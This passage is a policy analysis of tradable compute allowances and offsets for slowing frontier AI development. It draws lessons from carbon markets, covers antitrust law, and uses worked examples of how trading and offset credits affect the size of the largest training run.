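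The allocation formula determines which developers are short of allowances. To reach a total of 200,000 chips by grandfathering, the regulator would allot A and B about 74% of their present fleets, or 148,000 and 52,000 chips respectively, which would leave both short. If each were allotted 100,000 instead, B would have 30,000 to spare and A would need 100,000 more to cover its present fleet.

The economic case for trading rests on companies valuing compute differently. Suppose an H100 costs $2 an hour to run, and one more hour of its work is worth $5 to A and $3 to B. An allowance for that hour is worth up to $3 to A and $1 to B, so both gain if B sells it for $2. They keep trading until the next hour is worth the same to both. The industry then stays within the limit at the least possible loss, and the regulator doesn't have to know what an hour of compute is worth to anyone. In theory,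 the original allotment affects companies' profits but not which of them end up using the compute.

This argument assumes that every chip-hour is equally harmful, whether it adds to a small project or to the largest one in the industry.

### Bornstein and Bedi's market for inference

Bornstein and Bedi want AI companies to use compute more efficiently. They argue that the race to build ever larger systems shuts out academics and small companies, and raises energy use and carbon emissions. They propose a market in which efficient companies would earn money by selling spare compute allowances to inefficient ones.

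The scheme covers only inference for consumers. Bornstein and Bedi leave out training because they fear that a cap on all compute would be harsh, unrealistic and damaging to research. Inference still uses a lot of compute. By their figures, OpenAI handles 2.5 billion prompts a day at 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP each, which comes to about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, slightly more than A's whole fleet can do in 90 days.

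They allot allowances by benchmarking:

allowances = FLOP the company uses × benchmark × assistance factor

The benchmark is a standard amount of power per FLOP. The assistance factor is normally 1, but a regulator could raise it for a company that runs on clean energy or lower it for one that broke the rules the year before. A company finds how much computation its allowances cover by dividing them by the power it actually needs per FLOP.

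Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of inference and the benchmark is one allowance per unit, so each gets 100 allowances. If the first needs 0.8 allowances per unit and the second needs 1.2, the first sells its 20 spare allowances to the second, which is 20 short. The less efficient company pays the more efficient one, but together they still perform 200 units and neither has reduced its compute use. To force a reduction, the regulator has to set the benchmark below the industry average.

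Allotments also grow with use. A company that doubles its inference eventually gets twice the allowances, so the scheme has no fixed total. Bornstein and Bedi point out the same weakness in credit programmes, which reward companies for staying below a baseline and let total emissions rise as an industry grows. They expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, reducing the total FLOP used. But if the benchmark and a company's power use per FLOP both fall by half, its allowances cover as much computation as before, so the scheme would save power without limiting compute.

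#### The optimisation result

Bornstein and Bedi also prove that companies use less compute under their system. In their model, a company that uses x FLOP suffers a loss of x⁻ᵏ from its model's errors, where k is a positive number that describes how quickly more compute reduces them. It also pays a for each FLOP. The company chooses x to maximise

−x⁻ᵏ − ax

It keeps adding compute until the benefit of one more FLOP equals its cost, which gives

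x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

With trading, every FLOP also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold at a price b. The full cost of a FLOP becomes a + b, so the company chooses

x* = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

This is always smaller if b is positive. If k is 1 and an allowance costs as much as the computation itself, use falls by 29%. The number of allowances the company received doesn't appear in the formula and determines only whether the company buys or sells.

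The proof is correct but depends on strong assumptions. It takes the price b as given from outside the model. In a real market the price depends on supply, and if regulators hand out more allowances than companies want to use, the price falls towards zero and the reduction disappears. The model also covers a single year without banking (saving allowances for later), although the scheme would allow banking. Finally, the model holds each company's power per FLOP constant, so the result shows that companies compute less but not that they become more efficient.

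The most serious assumption is that the company's allotment is fixed when it decides how much to compute. But under the formula, more use now brings more allowances later. If each additional FLOP brings s FLOP of allowances, its real cost is a + b − sb. For a company exactly at the benchmark with an assistance factor of 1, s is 1 and the cost is a, as it would be without the scheme. A more efficient company would compute more than it would without the scheme. The rolling average that Bornstein and Bedi mention would weaken this incentive by adding a delay between use and allotment, but would not remove it.

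The larger problem for slowing AI is that the scheme leaves out training. A price on inference alone would make training relatively cheaper, so A might move chips from serving customers to training its next model, which is the opposite of what the 2026 pacing plans intend. Bornstein and Bedi weren't trying to slow frontier AI development, so this isn't a fault by their own aims.

### Christoph's risk-weighted permits

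Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published on the World Economic Forum's site in February 2026, proposes that a regulator cap the total compute used for "high-stakes" training runs in a given period. The regulator would define these runs by their compute and by signs of capability. Developers would get tradable permits measured in units of compute, and governments could spend the money from permit auctions on audits and testing in countries that lack them. Random audits and escalating penalties would make complying cheaper than cheating.

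The permits are weighted by risk. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and the likelihood of misuse, and their findings would determine a multiplier for the number of permits it needs. Christoph gives no figures, but suppose a developer with strong safeguards has a multiplier of 0.8 and one with weak safeguards has 1.5. For a run on 100,000 chips, the first needs permits for 80,000 and the second for 150,000. A developer would therefore save money by improving safety.

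Such weights also loosen the cap on compute. If all developers earned a multiplier of 0.8, permits for 200,000 chips would cover 250,000. That may be a fair exchange if the safeguards work. But someone has to judge the safeguards, and Christoph's main argument for regulating compute is that it avoids subjective judgements about models. He compares the weights to banking rules that require more capital for riskier loans, and accepts that those rules have similar problems with measurement and gaming.

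Christoph also acknowledges that compute is not itself a harm, and that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold. His main precedent, the European Union's carbon market, began in 2005 with too many permits, and their price crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%. This shows that a government can fix a badly set cap, although the fall also reflects changes the market didn't cause. The fix took years, and a compute market might not have that long if AI progress is speeding up.

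### What a trade does to the largest project

In the table, each developer receives 100,000 allowances and needs one per chip. It shows B selling its 30,000 unused allowances to A, as well as a more extreme trade in which B stops developing AI and sells all its allowances.

| | A's chips in use | B's chips in use | Total | A's largest 90-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 200,000 | 70,000 | 270,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
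| Limit without trading | 100,000 | 70,000 | 170,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| B sells 30,000 | 130,000 | 70,000 | 200,000 | 4.0 × 10²⁶ |
| B sells 100,000 | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |

The first trade stays within the combined limit of 200,000 chips, but it raises the compute in use by 30,000 chips, or 18%, because B would otherwise have left those allowances unused. The trade also makes A's largest run 30% bigger.

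In the last row the total is still 200,000, but A can again do the run it could have done with no limit. With more sellers and more chips, A could do an even larger run. If allowances can be traded, a firm limit on the industry's total can therefore fail to effectively limit its largest company.

The EPA's rule for measuring reductions would prevent the increase in the total. B has never used 30,000 of its allowances, so it could not sell them as a reduction. If B cut its use from 70,000 chips to 40,000, it could sell 30,000 allowances and the total would stay at 170,000, but A's largest run would still grow by 30%.

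Trading works well for carbon dioxide because the gas mixes throughout the atmosphere, so a tonne does the same damage wherever it is emitted. It works less well for pollutants that stay near their source, because one plant can buy enough allowances to harm people nearby while the regional total stays within the limit.

Some harms from AI depend on the total compute in use. Electricity demand is one, although its location also matters to a local grid. The number of AI systems doing people's jobs may be another. But supporters of pacing worry most that somebody will build a model too capable to control, and that risk depends mainly on the most advanced project. If 200,000 chips on one project would produce such a model and 100,000 would not, two projects of 100,000 chips are much safer than one of 200,000.

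If companies learn quickly from each other's experiments, progress depends largely on their combined research compute, and trading does little harm. If they keep their discoveries secret, the company with the most compute pulls ahead, and trading helps it do so. The speed of the whole field lies somewhere between these cases, but companies have become more secretive about their methods, which makes the second case more relevant to policy.

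Allowances would probably also flow to the largest developer. A has 100,000 idle chips that it has already paid for, so it needs only the allowances. B would have to buy chips and find power before it could use more allowances. A leading company may also get more out of each hour of research.

### Keeping the largest project small

Regulators could limit this concentration by changing the trading rules. The table applies several possible rules to B's sale of 30,000 allowances and compares each result with the largest run A could do without trading.

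| Rule | A's chips in use | Total | Change in A's largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free trading | 130,000 | 200,000 | +30% |
| Ceiling of 110,000 chips per developer | 110,000 | 180,000 | +10% |
| Two bought allowances for each extra chip | 115,000 | 185,000 | +15% |
| Risk multiplier of 0.8 for A | 162,500 | 232,500 | +63% |
| Risk multiplier of 1.5 for A | 86,667 | 156,667 | −13% |

A ceiling per buyer works most directly, but a tighter ceiling reduces the gains from trade. If the ceiling were 100,000 chips, A couldn't use any allowances it bought, and the scheme would be an ordinary limit per developer. The ceiling also has to count affiliates and joint projects.

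A ceiling on each training run would interfere less. A could use 130,000 chips in total but put no more than 100,000 chips' worth of work into one model. The regulator would have to set this ceiling in FLOP and decide how to count fine-tuning and synthetic data. American air law also combines tradable and fixed limits. Power companies have traded sulphur dioxide allowances since the 1990s, but a plant with plenty of allowances still has to obey local air-quality rules.

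With discounting, a buyer receives only some of the allowances it buys, and the regulator cancels the rest. This limits total compute better than it limits concentration. If A receives one allowance for every two it buys, trading reduces the total once B sells more than 60,000, because B then gives up more compute than A gains. If B sold all 100,000, the total would be 150,000 chips, but A would have all of them, and its largest run would be 50% bigger than without trading.

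Risk weights can reduce or increase concentration, as the last two rows show. A well-funded leader is likely to have the best safety staff and evaluation results, so it could easily earn the low multiplier and end up with the largest run. Regulators could correct this with a multiplier that rises with project size. If each chip beyond the first 100,000 required two allowances, A's 130,000 allowances would cover 115,000 chips. A steeper increase would restrain A further, although no multiplier sets an absolute maximum for a company willing to pay for more allowances.

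A ban on banking, which means saving unused allowances for a later period, stops a developer from concentrating its compute in one period. Suppose A's allowance is 100,000 chips per 90-day period and it runs only 50,000 in the first. If it may save the rest, it can run 150,000 chips in the next period and make its largest 90-day run 50% bigger without buying more allowances. But allowances that expire make prices unstable. The EU didn't let companies carry their first carbon allowances beyond 2007, and with too many in circulation the price fell nearly to zero that year. For a compute market, unstable prices are probably the lesser problem, because the limit is meant to prevent a sudden surge by one developer.

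Of these remedies, only a fixed ceiling that nobody can trade away guarantees a limit on the size of the largest project. The others make large projects more expensive, which may not deter the leading developers, since they have shown they will pay a great deal for compute.

### A market with few traders

Carbon markets have thousands of participants, but Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American companies at the AI frontier. A few of them could therefore control the price of allowances. The companies are also direct rivals, which gives them reasons to trade that have little to do with saving money.

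A might buy B's 30,000 spare allowances to stop B from growing. If A left them unused, total compute would stay at 170,000 chips, which suits a slowdown. B might likewise refuse to sell to A at any price, or sell only to A's competitors. A new company with no allotment would have to buy allowances from the companies it hoped to challenge. Regulators could hold regular auctions, set aside allowances for newcomers and take back any that a company doesn't use, although taking them back encourages companies to use compute they don't need.

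Bornstein and Bedi expect small, efficient companies to benefit because they could earn part of their income by selling allowances. Under their formula, however, a start-up with 1% of the market leader's inference gets about 1% as many allowances. If it is 20% more efficient than the benchmark, it can sell a fifth of them, which is enough for the leader to increase its inference by about 0.2%. The income would be small unless allowances were very expensive. If every company got the same allotment, small companies would earn much more, but mostly because they stayed small.

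### If the companies ran the market themselves

Companies could try to set up such a market without waiting for Congress. In the United States this would be legally risky, and trading would increase the risk.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds without considering the reasons for them. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) lists limits on output among these kinds. Felstead notes that everything that makes a joint pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, also helps to prove an illegal agreement.

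In an allowance market, the companies would have to agree on a total amount of compute, which limits output, and divide it among themselves, much as a cartel gives its members quotas. They would also have to tell each other or a common administrator how much compute they use. If one company bought allowances from another, a court could see it as paying a competitor not to grow.

Even a court that weighed benefits against harms might not count safety as a benefit. Felstead points to a 1978 case in which an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is beneficial. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people outside the industry, but a company would have to litigate for years to find out. Holland & Knight add that the existing law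 on joint research gives only partial protection.

Private plaintiffs have already sued over much looser coordination. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want triple damages and an injunction. Their evidence is almost entirely the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that some discussions would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said two days later that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. No court appears to have ruled yet. A signed agreement with quotas and payments would give such plaintiffs far stronger evidence.

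The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, whose remark gave the article its title, suspects that regulation with an exemption would protect the companies from competitors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts it consulted also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies.

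Antitrust guidance would help with some kinds of safety work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* discusses a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats. Companies might share model vulnerabilities on similar terms. But training investment and the pace of innovation are much closer to what antitrust law protects, and agency guidance doesn't stop private lawsuits. The Justice Department can also tell a company in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but it can later reverse its position. Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, note that it relaunched this service in July 2026 and withdrew a 1987 letter four weeks later.

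Netting inside one company carries much less antitrust risk, because section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement between at least two parties. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire with each other under section 1. A developer could move compute among its own sites and wholly owned subsidiaries without this concern. Sharing compute with a jointly owned research company would be less safe.

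A statute would also remove most of the antitrust risk from trades between companies. Felstead argues that obeying a binding law is plainly not a conspiracy, although he sees no sign that Congress will pass such a law soon. The law would have to authorise the trades as well as the limit, since a company could comply with a limit without buying anything from a rival. Even then, a company that hoarded allowances to exclude competitors might face a separate claim of monopolisation. Congress could reduce both risks by having a regulator auction allowances and buy back spare ones, so that companies never have to negotiate with each other.

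## Offsets from outside the limit

A developer that buys an offset pays a company outside the limit to use less compute, and adds the credit to its own allowance. Nobody under the limit gives anything up, whereas a developer that sells an allowance gives up a right that the regulator has already counted. With an offset, total compute therefore depends on whether the seller really uses less than it would have used without the deal.

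### From baseline to credit

The largest offset programme so far is the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), part of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. It let industrialised countries meet some of their emissions targets by paying for reductions in developing countries. *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) describes how a project such as a wind farm earned credits.

The project's developer first forecast what emissions would be without the project, which was called the baseline. For a wind farm, the developer usually assumed that its electricity would replace the same amount from the region's existing power plants, at their average emissions per unit of electricity. The developer then claimed the difference between the baseline and the project's own emissions as the reduction. The developer also had to show that the farm needed the credits, by calculating its rate of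 return with and without them. The farm qualified if only the rate with credits reached a benchmark.

The host government, an accredited auditor and the CDM's board each reviewed the application. Once the farm was running and an outside check had confirmed its output, the UN issued one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. A regulated company could then buy a credit to cover a tonne of its own emissions and retire it so that nobody could use it again.

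For a credit to make up for the extra emissions it permits, it has to meet four conditions:

- Additionality: the reduction would not have happened without the money from credits.
- No leakage: the activity doesn't move somewhere else, or the credit leaves out the part that does.
- Permanence: nothing reverses the reduction later, as a fire does in a protected forest.
- No double counting: only one buyer uses the reduction to meet a target.

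The same steps could produce a compute credit. Suppose A is at its limit of 100,000 chips and wants to use 30,000 more. It pays C, a data-centre company outside the limit, to switch off 30,000 of its 50,000 chips. C claims it would have run all 50,000, but it had customers for only 30,000, so the other 20,000 would have stood idle anyway.

| Chips in use | Without the deal | With the deal | Change |
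|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 130,000 | +30,000 |
| C, according to its claim | 50,000 | 20,000 | −30,000 |
| C, in fact | 30,000 | 20,000 | −10,000 |
| A and C, according to the claim | 150,000 | 150,000 | 0 |
| A and C, in fact | 130,000 | 150,000 | +20,000 |

An auditor could read C's meters and correctly confirm that 20,000 chips are running. The error is in the baseline, which no meter can show. For any offset:

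rise in total use = credits used × (1 − share of credits that are real)

Only a third of C's credits represent real reductions, so 30,000 of them raise total use by 20,000 chips. If the customers that C turned away rented 4,000 chips elsewhere, the real reduction would fall from 10,000 chips to 6,000, and total use would rise by 24,000 instead of 20,000.

The price also tends to attract the wrong chips, those that are already idle, a problem economists call adverse selection. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, C loses roughly that much, less the cost of power, when it switches off a chip that has a customer, but nothing when it switches off an idle one. If A offers $1 an hour, C will probably switch off only idle chips.

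### How many carbon credits were real

Calel and colleagues couldn't observe what Indian developers would have built without the CDM, so they looked for wind farms that clearly didn't need it. They compared farms built in the same state and year. If a farm with credits was larger, windier and closer to the electricity grid than one built without credits, it was almost certainly more profitable, and its developer would very likely have built it anyway. In 2011, for example, a 91.8 MW farm at Jangi in Gujarat received credits. Ten miles away, another developer built a 7.5 MW farm without them, on a less windy site three miles farther from the nearest substation.

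The study covered 1,346 wind farms built between 1992 and 2013, of which 476 had registered for credits. By this test, 257 of these clearly didn't need the credits, and they accounted for 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind power. If buyers used all of those farms' credits to emit more, global emissions rose by 28 million tonnes. A lottery among the wind farms would have given fewer credits to farms that clearly didn't need them.

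The 52% is a minimum, because the method finds only the obvious cases. The remaining farms could in theory have made up for them by encouraging others to build, but each of their credits would have had to represent 2.12 tonnes instead of one. Some unobserved difference between the farms might also explain the pattern. Calel and colleagues repeated the comparison within villages, turbine makers and types of developer, and concluded that such a difference would have to match the CDM's decisions almost perfectly to overturn the result.

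They blame the selection process. Indian authorities wanted projects that contributed as much as possible to development, which favoured big farms on good sites. The CDM's board had little capacity to reject the projects that governments sent it. Officials also could not verify the rates of return that developers calculated.

Other kinds of project have also done badly, some worse than others. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, using only studies with an experiment or a credible comparison. The projects it could score had earned 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those issued. About 812 million of these credits probably didn't correspond to real reductions, and the remaining 16% or so did.

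| Type of project | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Wind power in China | 0% |
| Forest management in the United States | 0% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Destroying SF₆, an industrial gas | 16% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants | 68% |

The zeros mean that studies found no statistically significant reduction, which doesn't prove that every project failed. Probst and colleagues left the Indian wind study out of the average because it gives only a minimum. Their sample isn't a random selection of all credits, and they found no suitable studies of some large categories, such as waste management. The 16% is therefore a poor forecast for any new programme, but the causes of the failures behind it could recur with chips.

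In the American forest programme, regulators often set the baseline at the average amount of carbon stored in similar forests nearby. Owners enrolled land they had logged less than average for decades, and earned credits without changing anything. The same could happen if a regulator set the baseline for data centres at an industry average. If the average data centre ran 70% of its chips and C had always run 60%, C would earn credits for a tenth of its fleet without switching off any chips.

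Developers of wind farms in China earned much more from electricity than from credits, so the credits rarely determined whether they built. Refrigerant makers, by contrast, could earn far more from credits for destroying HFC-23 than from selling refrigerant, and Calel and colleagues cite evidence that factories in China and Russia ran overtime to produce more HFC-23 for this reason. A data-centre owner could similarly fill a hall with old chips to be paid for switching them off.

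Better measurement solves part of this problem. Most cookstove projects relied on occasional surveys, where people may tell interviewers what they think they want to hear. The method with the least over-crediting was to meter the stoves or their fuel directly. Chips are easier to meter than stoves, so a compute credit could avoid many such errors. But metering doesn't determine the baseline, and even independent researchers disagree about it. When two teams evaluated the same 26 forest-protection projects, one found that 10.5% of the credits were real and the other found 18.5%.

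### How far offsets count today

Climate regulators have responded to this record in different ways.

| Programme | How far offsets count | Effect on the limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU emissions trading system, at present | International credits don't count | None |
| EU target for 2040 | Up to 5% of 1990 net emissions, from 2036 | Allows higher emissions within the EU |
| California, emissions of 2021–2025 | Up to 4% of what a company owes | Allows emissions above the cap |
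| California, emissions from 2026 | Up to 6% of what a company owes | Each credit removes an allowance from the next year's budget |
| CORSIA, for international flights | All emissions above a baseline | No cap on emissions |

#### The European Union

European companies could once use CDM credits in place of allowances. In a paper for the German Environment Agency, *Article 6 credits in the EU ETS 1*, Montrone, Leukers and colleagues (2026) review the arguments against returning to that system. Credits had contributed to a surplus of allowances and low prices, and many were of poor quality. Companies that bought their own credits looked for the cheapest ones and paid little attention to the projects that generated them.

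The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/667* (2026) again allows international credits to count toward the EU's overall target. Net emissions in 2040 must be 90% below the 1990 level, but from 2036 credits can supply up to five of those percentage points. Net emissions within the EU could therefore be 50% higher, at 15% of the 1990 level instead of 10%. The credits must be additional and permanent, and nobody may count them twice. The European Parliament's *EU climate law* presents the credits as flexibility for member states and notes that the share is two percentage points higher than the European Commission had proposed.

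Even this ceiling is ambiguous. Montrone and colleagues calculate that it allows 236 million tonnes of credits if the 5% is a total for 2036 to 2040, but 1,182 million if it applies to each year separately. A compute law that let offsets cover "5% of the limit" would also need to specify the period.

In July 2026 the Commission proposed bringing some credits into the trading system, but the proposal is not yet law. According to the International Carbon Action Partnership's summary, *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026), the EU would auction up to 260 million allowances and spend the money on up to 260 million tonnes of credits. That amount would exceed the ceiling if the ceiling were a five-year total, so the Commission evidently doesn't read it that way. A central facility would buy the credits, so companies would buy ordinary allowances and never choose credits themselves.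 If good credits were unavailable, the cap would fall faster from 2036.

Central purchasing gives officials more control over quality, but they still can't observe the baseline. Graichen, Gores and colleagues object in *Assessing the 2026 Commission proposal for the EU ETS 1* that the plan raises emissions inside the system without guaranteeing matching cuts outside it. The UN's rules for new credits under the Paris Agreement provide a small margin by requiring at least 2% of them to be cancelled. If only 16% of credits represented real cuts, a regulator would have to cancel 84% to keep total emissions from rising.

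#### California

California let each company use offsets for up to 4% of its obligation for 2021 to 2025 and raised the limit to 6% in 2026. Under the California Code of Regulations, at most half of the permitted amount may come from projects without direct environmental benefits in the state.

The state also changed its cap so that, for emissions from 2026 onwards, each offset a company uses removes one allowance from the following year's budget. IETA (2025), a trade association for carbon markets, expects the first removals in 2028, because companies settle their 2026 emissions in 2027. The regulator adopted rules for the change in May 2026, according to ICAP's *California Air Resources Board adopts regulatory updates to the Cap-and-Invest Program* (2026).

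If a 6% ceiling applied to compute, A could run about 106,400 chips, with 100,000 covered by its allowance and 6,400 by offsets. California's removal rule would then cut the industry's allowances by 6,400 the next year. Total use over the two years would stay within the original limits even if every credit were worthless, and any real reduction by C would lower the total. This protects the climate well, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does much the same damage in either year, but it protects less against a fast-moving AI project, because A could train a larger model now and the whole industry would make up for it later.

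#### International aviation

CORSIA, the UN aviation agency's emissions scheme, relies on offsets far more heavily. It sets no maximum for emissions. Since 2024, participating airlines have had to cover emissions above 85% of the 2019 level, which they can do entirely with credits. They can also reduce the amount they must cover by using cleaner fuels. The usual argument for this design is that airlines have few cheap ways to cut their own emissions.

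The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) reports that CORSIA has "not been sufficiently strengthened yet". The Commission therefore wants to apply the EU's carbon price to departing flights of up to 5,000 km, deducting what airlines pay under CORSIA. It would reassess CORSIA in 2032, and either narrow the EU's coverage if the scheme is working or consider extending coverage to all departing flights if it isn't.

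### Four possible AI offsets

Christoph's permit scheme doesn't include credits for reductions made outside the cap, and he lists "questionable offsets" among the problems that carbon markets have had. The closest features to offsets in AI trading schemes are his risk multiplier, which rewards strong safeguards, and Bornstein and Bedi's assistance factor, which can reward clean energy.

A regulator who wanted true offsets might consider four kinds of credit.

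| What A pays for | Additional? | Leakage | Permanence | Double counting | Effect on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others idle their chips | Hard to prove | Customers rent elsewhere | Work may resume later | Needs a shared register | Reduces it if the chips were doing AI research |
| Others retire their chips | Doubtful for old chips | Owners buy replacements | Good | Serial numbers prevent it | Reduces it if the chips were doing AI research |
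| Safety research | Hard to prove | Some results advance capabilities | Good | Could also count toward a legal duty | No direct reduction |
| Clean power | Often doubtful | Fossil plants may sell their power elsewhere | Lasts while the plant runs | Needs a shared register | None, or an increase |

#### Paying others to idle chips

This is the closest match to a carbon offset, since A gains chip-hours and C gives them up. Apart from the baseline, the main difficulty is knowing what C used its chips for. If C used them to forecast the weather or answer customers' questions, and A uses its extra 30,000 for capabilities research, total compute may stay the same while capabilities research grows by 30,000 chips. To prevent this, a regulator would have to credit only chips that C would otherwise have used for such research. That requires the kind of job log that Larsen and Dean propose, which C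 has no duty to keep.

C's customers could also postpone their work until the contract ends. By then A may have finished a model, which it would keep after C switches its chips back on. Even if every credit were real, A's largest run would grow by 30%, just as it would if A bought B's allowances.

#### Retiring chips

If C destroys its chips, it can't use them again. Inspectors could check the serial numbers and witness the destruction, which makes the reduction easier to verify than a promise to leave chips switched off.

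Owners would offer their oldest chips first. It takes about 95,000 of the older A100s to match the 30,000 H100s that A wants to use. If C was going to scrap its A100s in six months, destroying them now offsets at most six months of A's extra use. C might also spend the payment on newer chips, which would use less power and fit in the same building. A credible credit would have to expire when the old chips would have worn out, and C would have to agree not to replace them.

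#### Funding safety research

Safety research does not reduce the number of chips running. It might reduce the danger from A's models, perhaps by more than a small cut in compute would, but nobody has a way to convert that benefit into an amount of compute. In a carbon market, emissions and offsets are both measured in tonnes. A compute regulator would have to decide how many chip-hours a better method of monitoring models is worth, probably before anyone knew whether the method worked.

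A might also have funded the research anyway, since leading developers already employ safety researchers. If the law separately requires a minimum share of compute for safety, only work beyond that minimum could earn a credit. Some of the results may also help A build more capable models, in which case the payment would add to the activity the limit is meant to slow.

#### Buying clean power

A wind farm can make up for the emissions of A's data centres, but emissions are a different harm from the one the compute limit addresses. A's models would be just as capable as if it had burned coal. New power plants could speed up AI development, because developers often wait years for electricity. The Indian evidence also applies directly here, since A might buy credits from a wind farm that somebody would have built without its money.

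A credit for clean power would make sense under a law that limits the emissions from computing. If the law is meant to slow AI, the credit would let A do more of the restricted work in return for a benefit that doesn't reduce the risk.

### Arguments for allowing offsets

The economic argument for offsets is that, like allowance trading, they make a limit cheaper to meet. Suppose an extra chip-hour is worth $6 to A after running costs, and C will give one up for $2. The deal saves $4 if the credit is real. But if only a third of credits are real, A must buy three, for $6, for each hour that C actually gives up, which wipes out the saving.

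Better credits also cost more. Carbon Market Watch (2026), a campaign group that opposes the EU's plan, estimates that international credits would cost the EU about €50 billion, and calls its assumed price of €70 per credit conservative. Montrone and colleagues add that companies that rely on credits may postpone their own cuts, which keeps their demand for allowances high and can cancel out the savings. A would be in a similar position if it planned its research around 130,000 chips and then could not renew C's contract.

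Supporters can also argue that offsets reach places where the limit has no legal force. An American law can't force a foreign data centre to switch off, but an American company could pay its operator to do so. This is an advantage, particularly if there would otherwise be no reduction there. But the payments also give the foreign government a reason to stay outside the limit, because its companies could no longer sell these credits once they had a limit of their own. Those companies could also claim more credits by announcing data centres they never intended to build, and the American regulator would have no inspectors there to check. Payments to a Chinese developer would be politically difficult. The European Parliament asked for safeguards against funding projects contrary to the EU's strategic interests, and AI chips would raise that concern more strongly than wind farms do.

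A government can pay for outside reductions without letting anyone exceed the limit in return. Montrone and colleagues cite two research institutes that want the EU to use international credits only to go beyond its 90% target. Similarly, a government could buy old chips abroad and destroy them while keeping A's limit at 100,000. If the purchase achieved nothing, the government would have wasted money, but no one would be allowed extra compute because of it.

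The same reply applies to the hope that offsets would raise money for safety work. That work may well need the money, but a regulator can raise it without letting A run another 30,000 chips. A fee of 50 cents per chip-hour on A's 100,000 permitted chips would raise about $438 million a year if they ran all the time. Permit auctions like Christoph's would also raise money.
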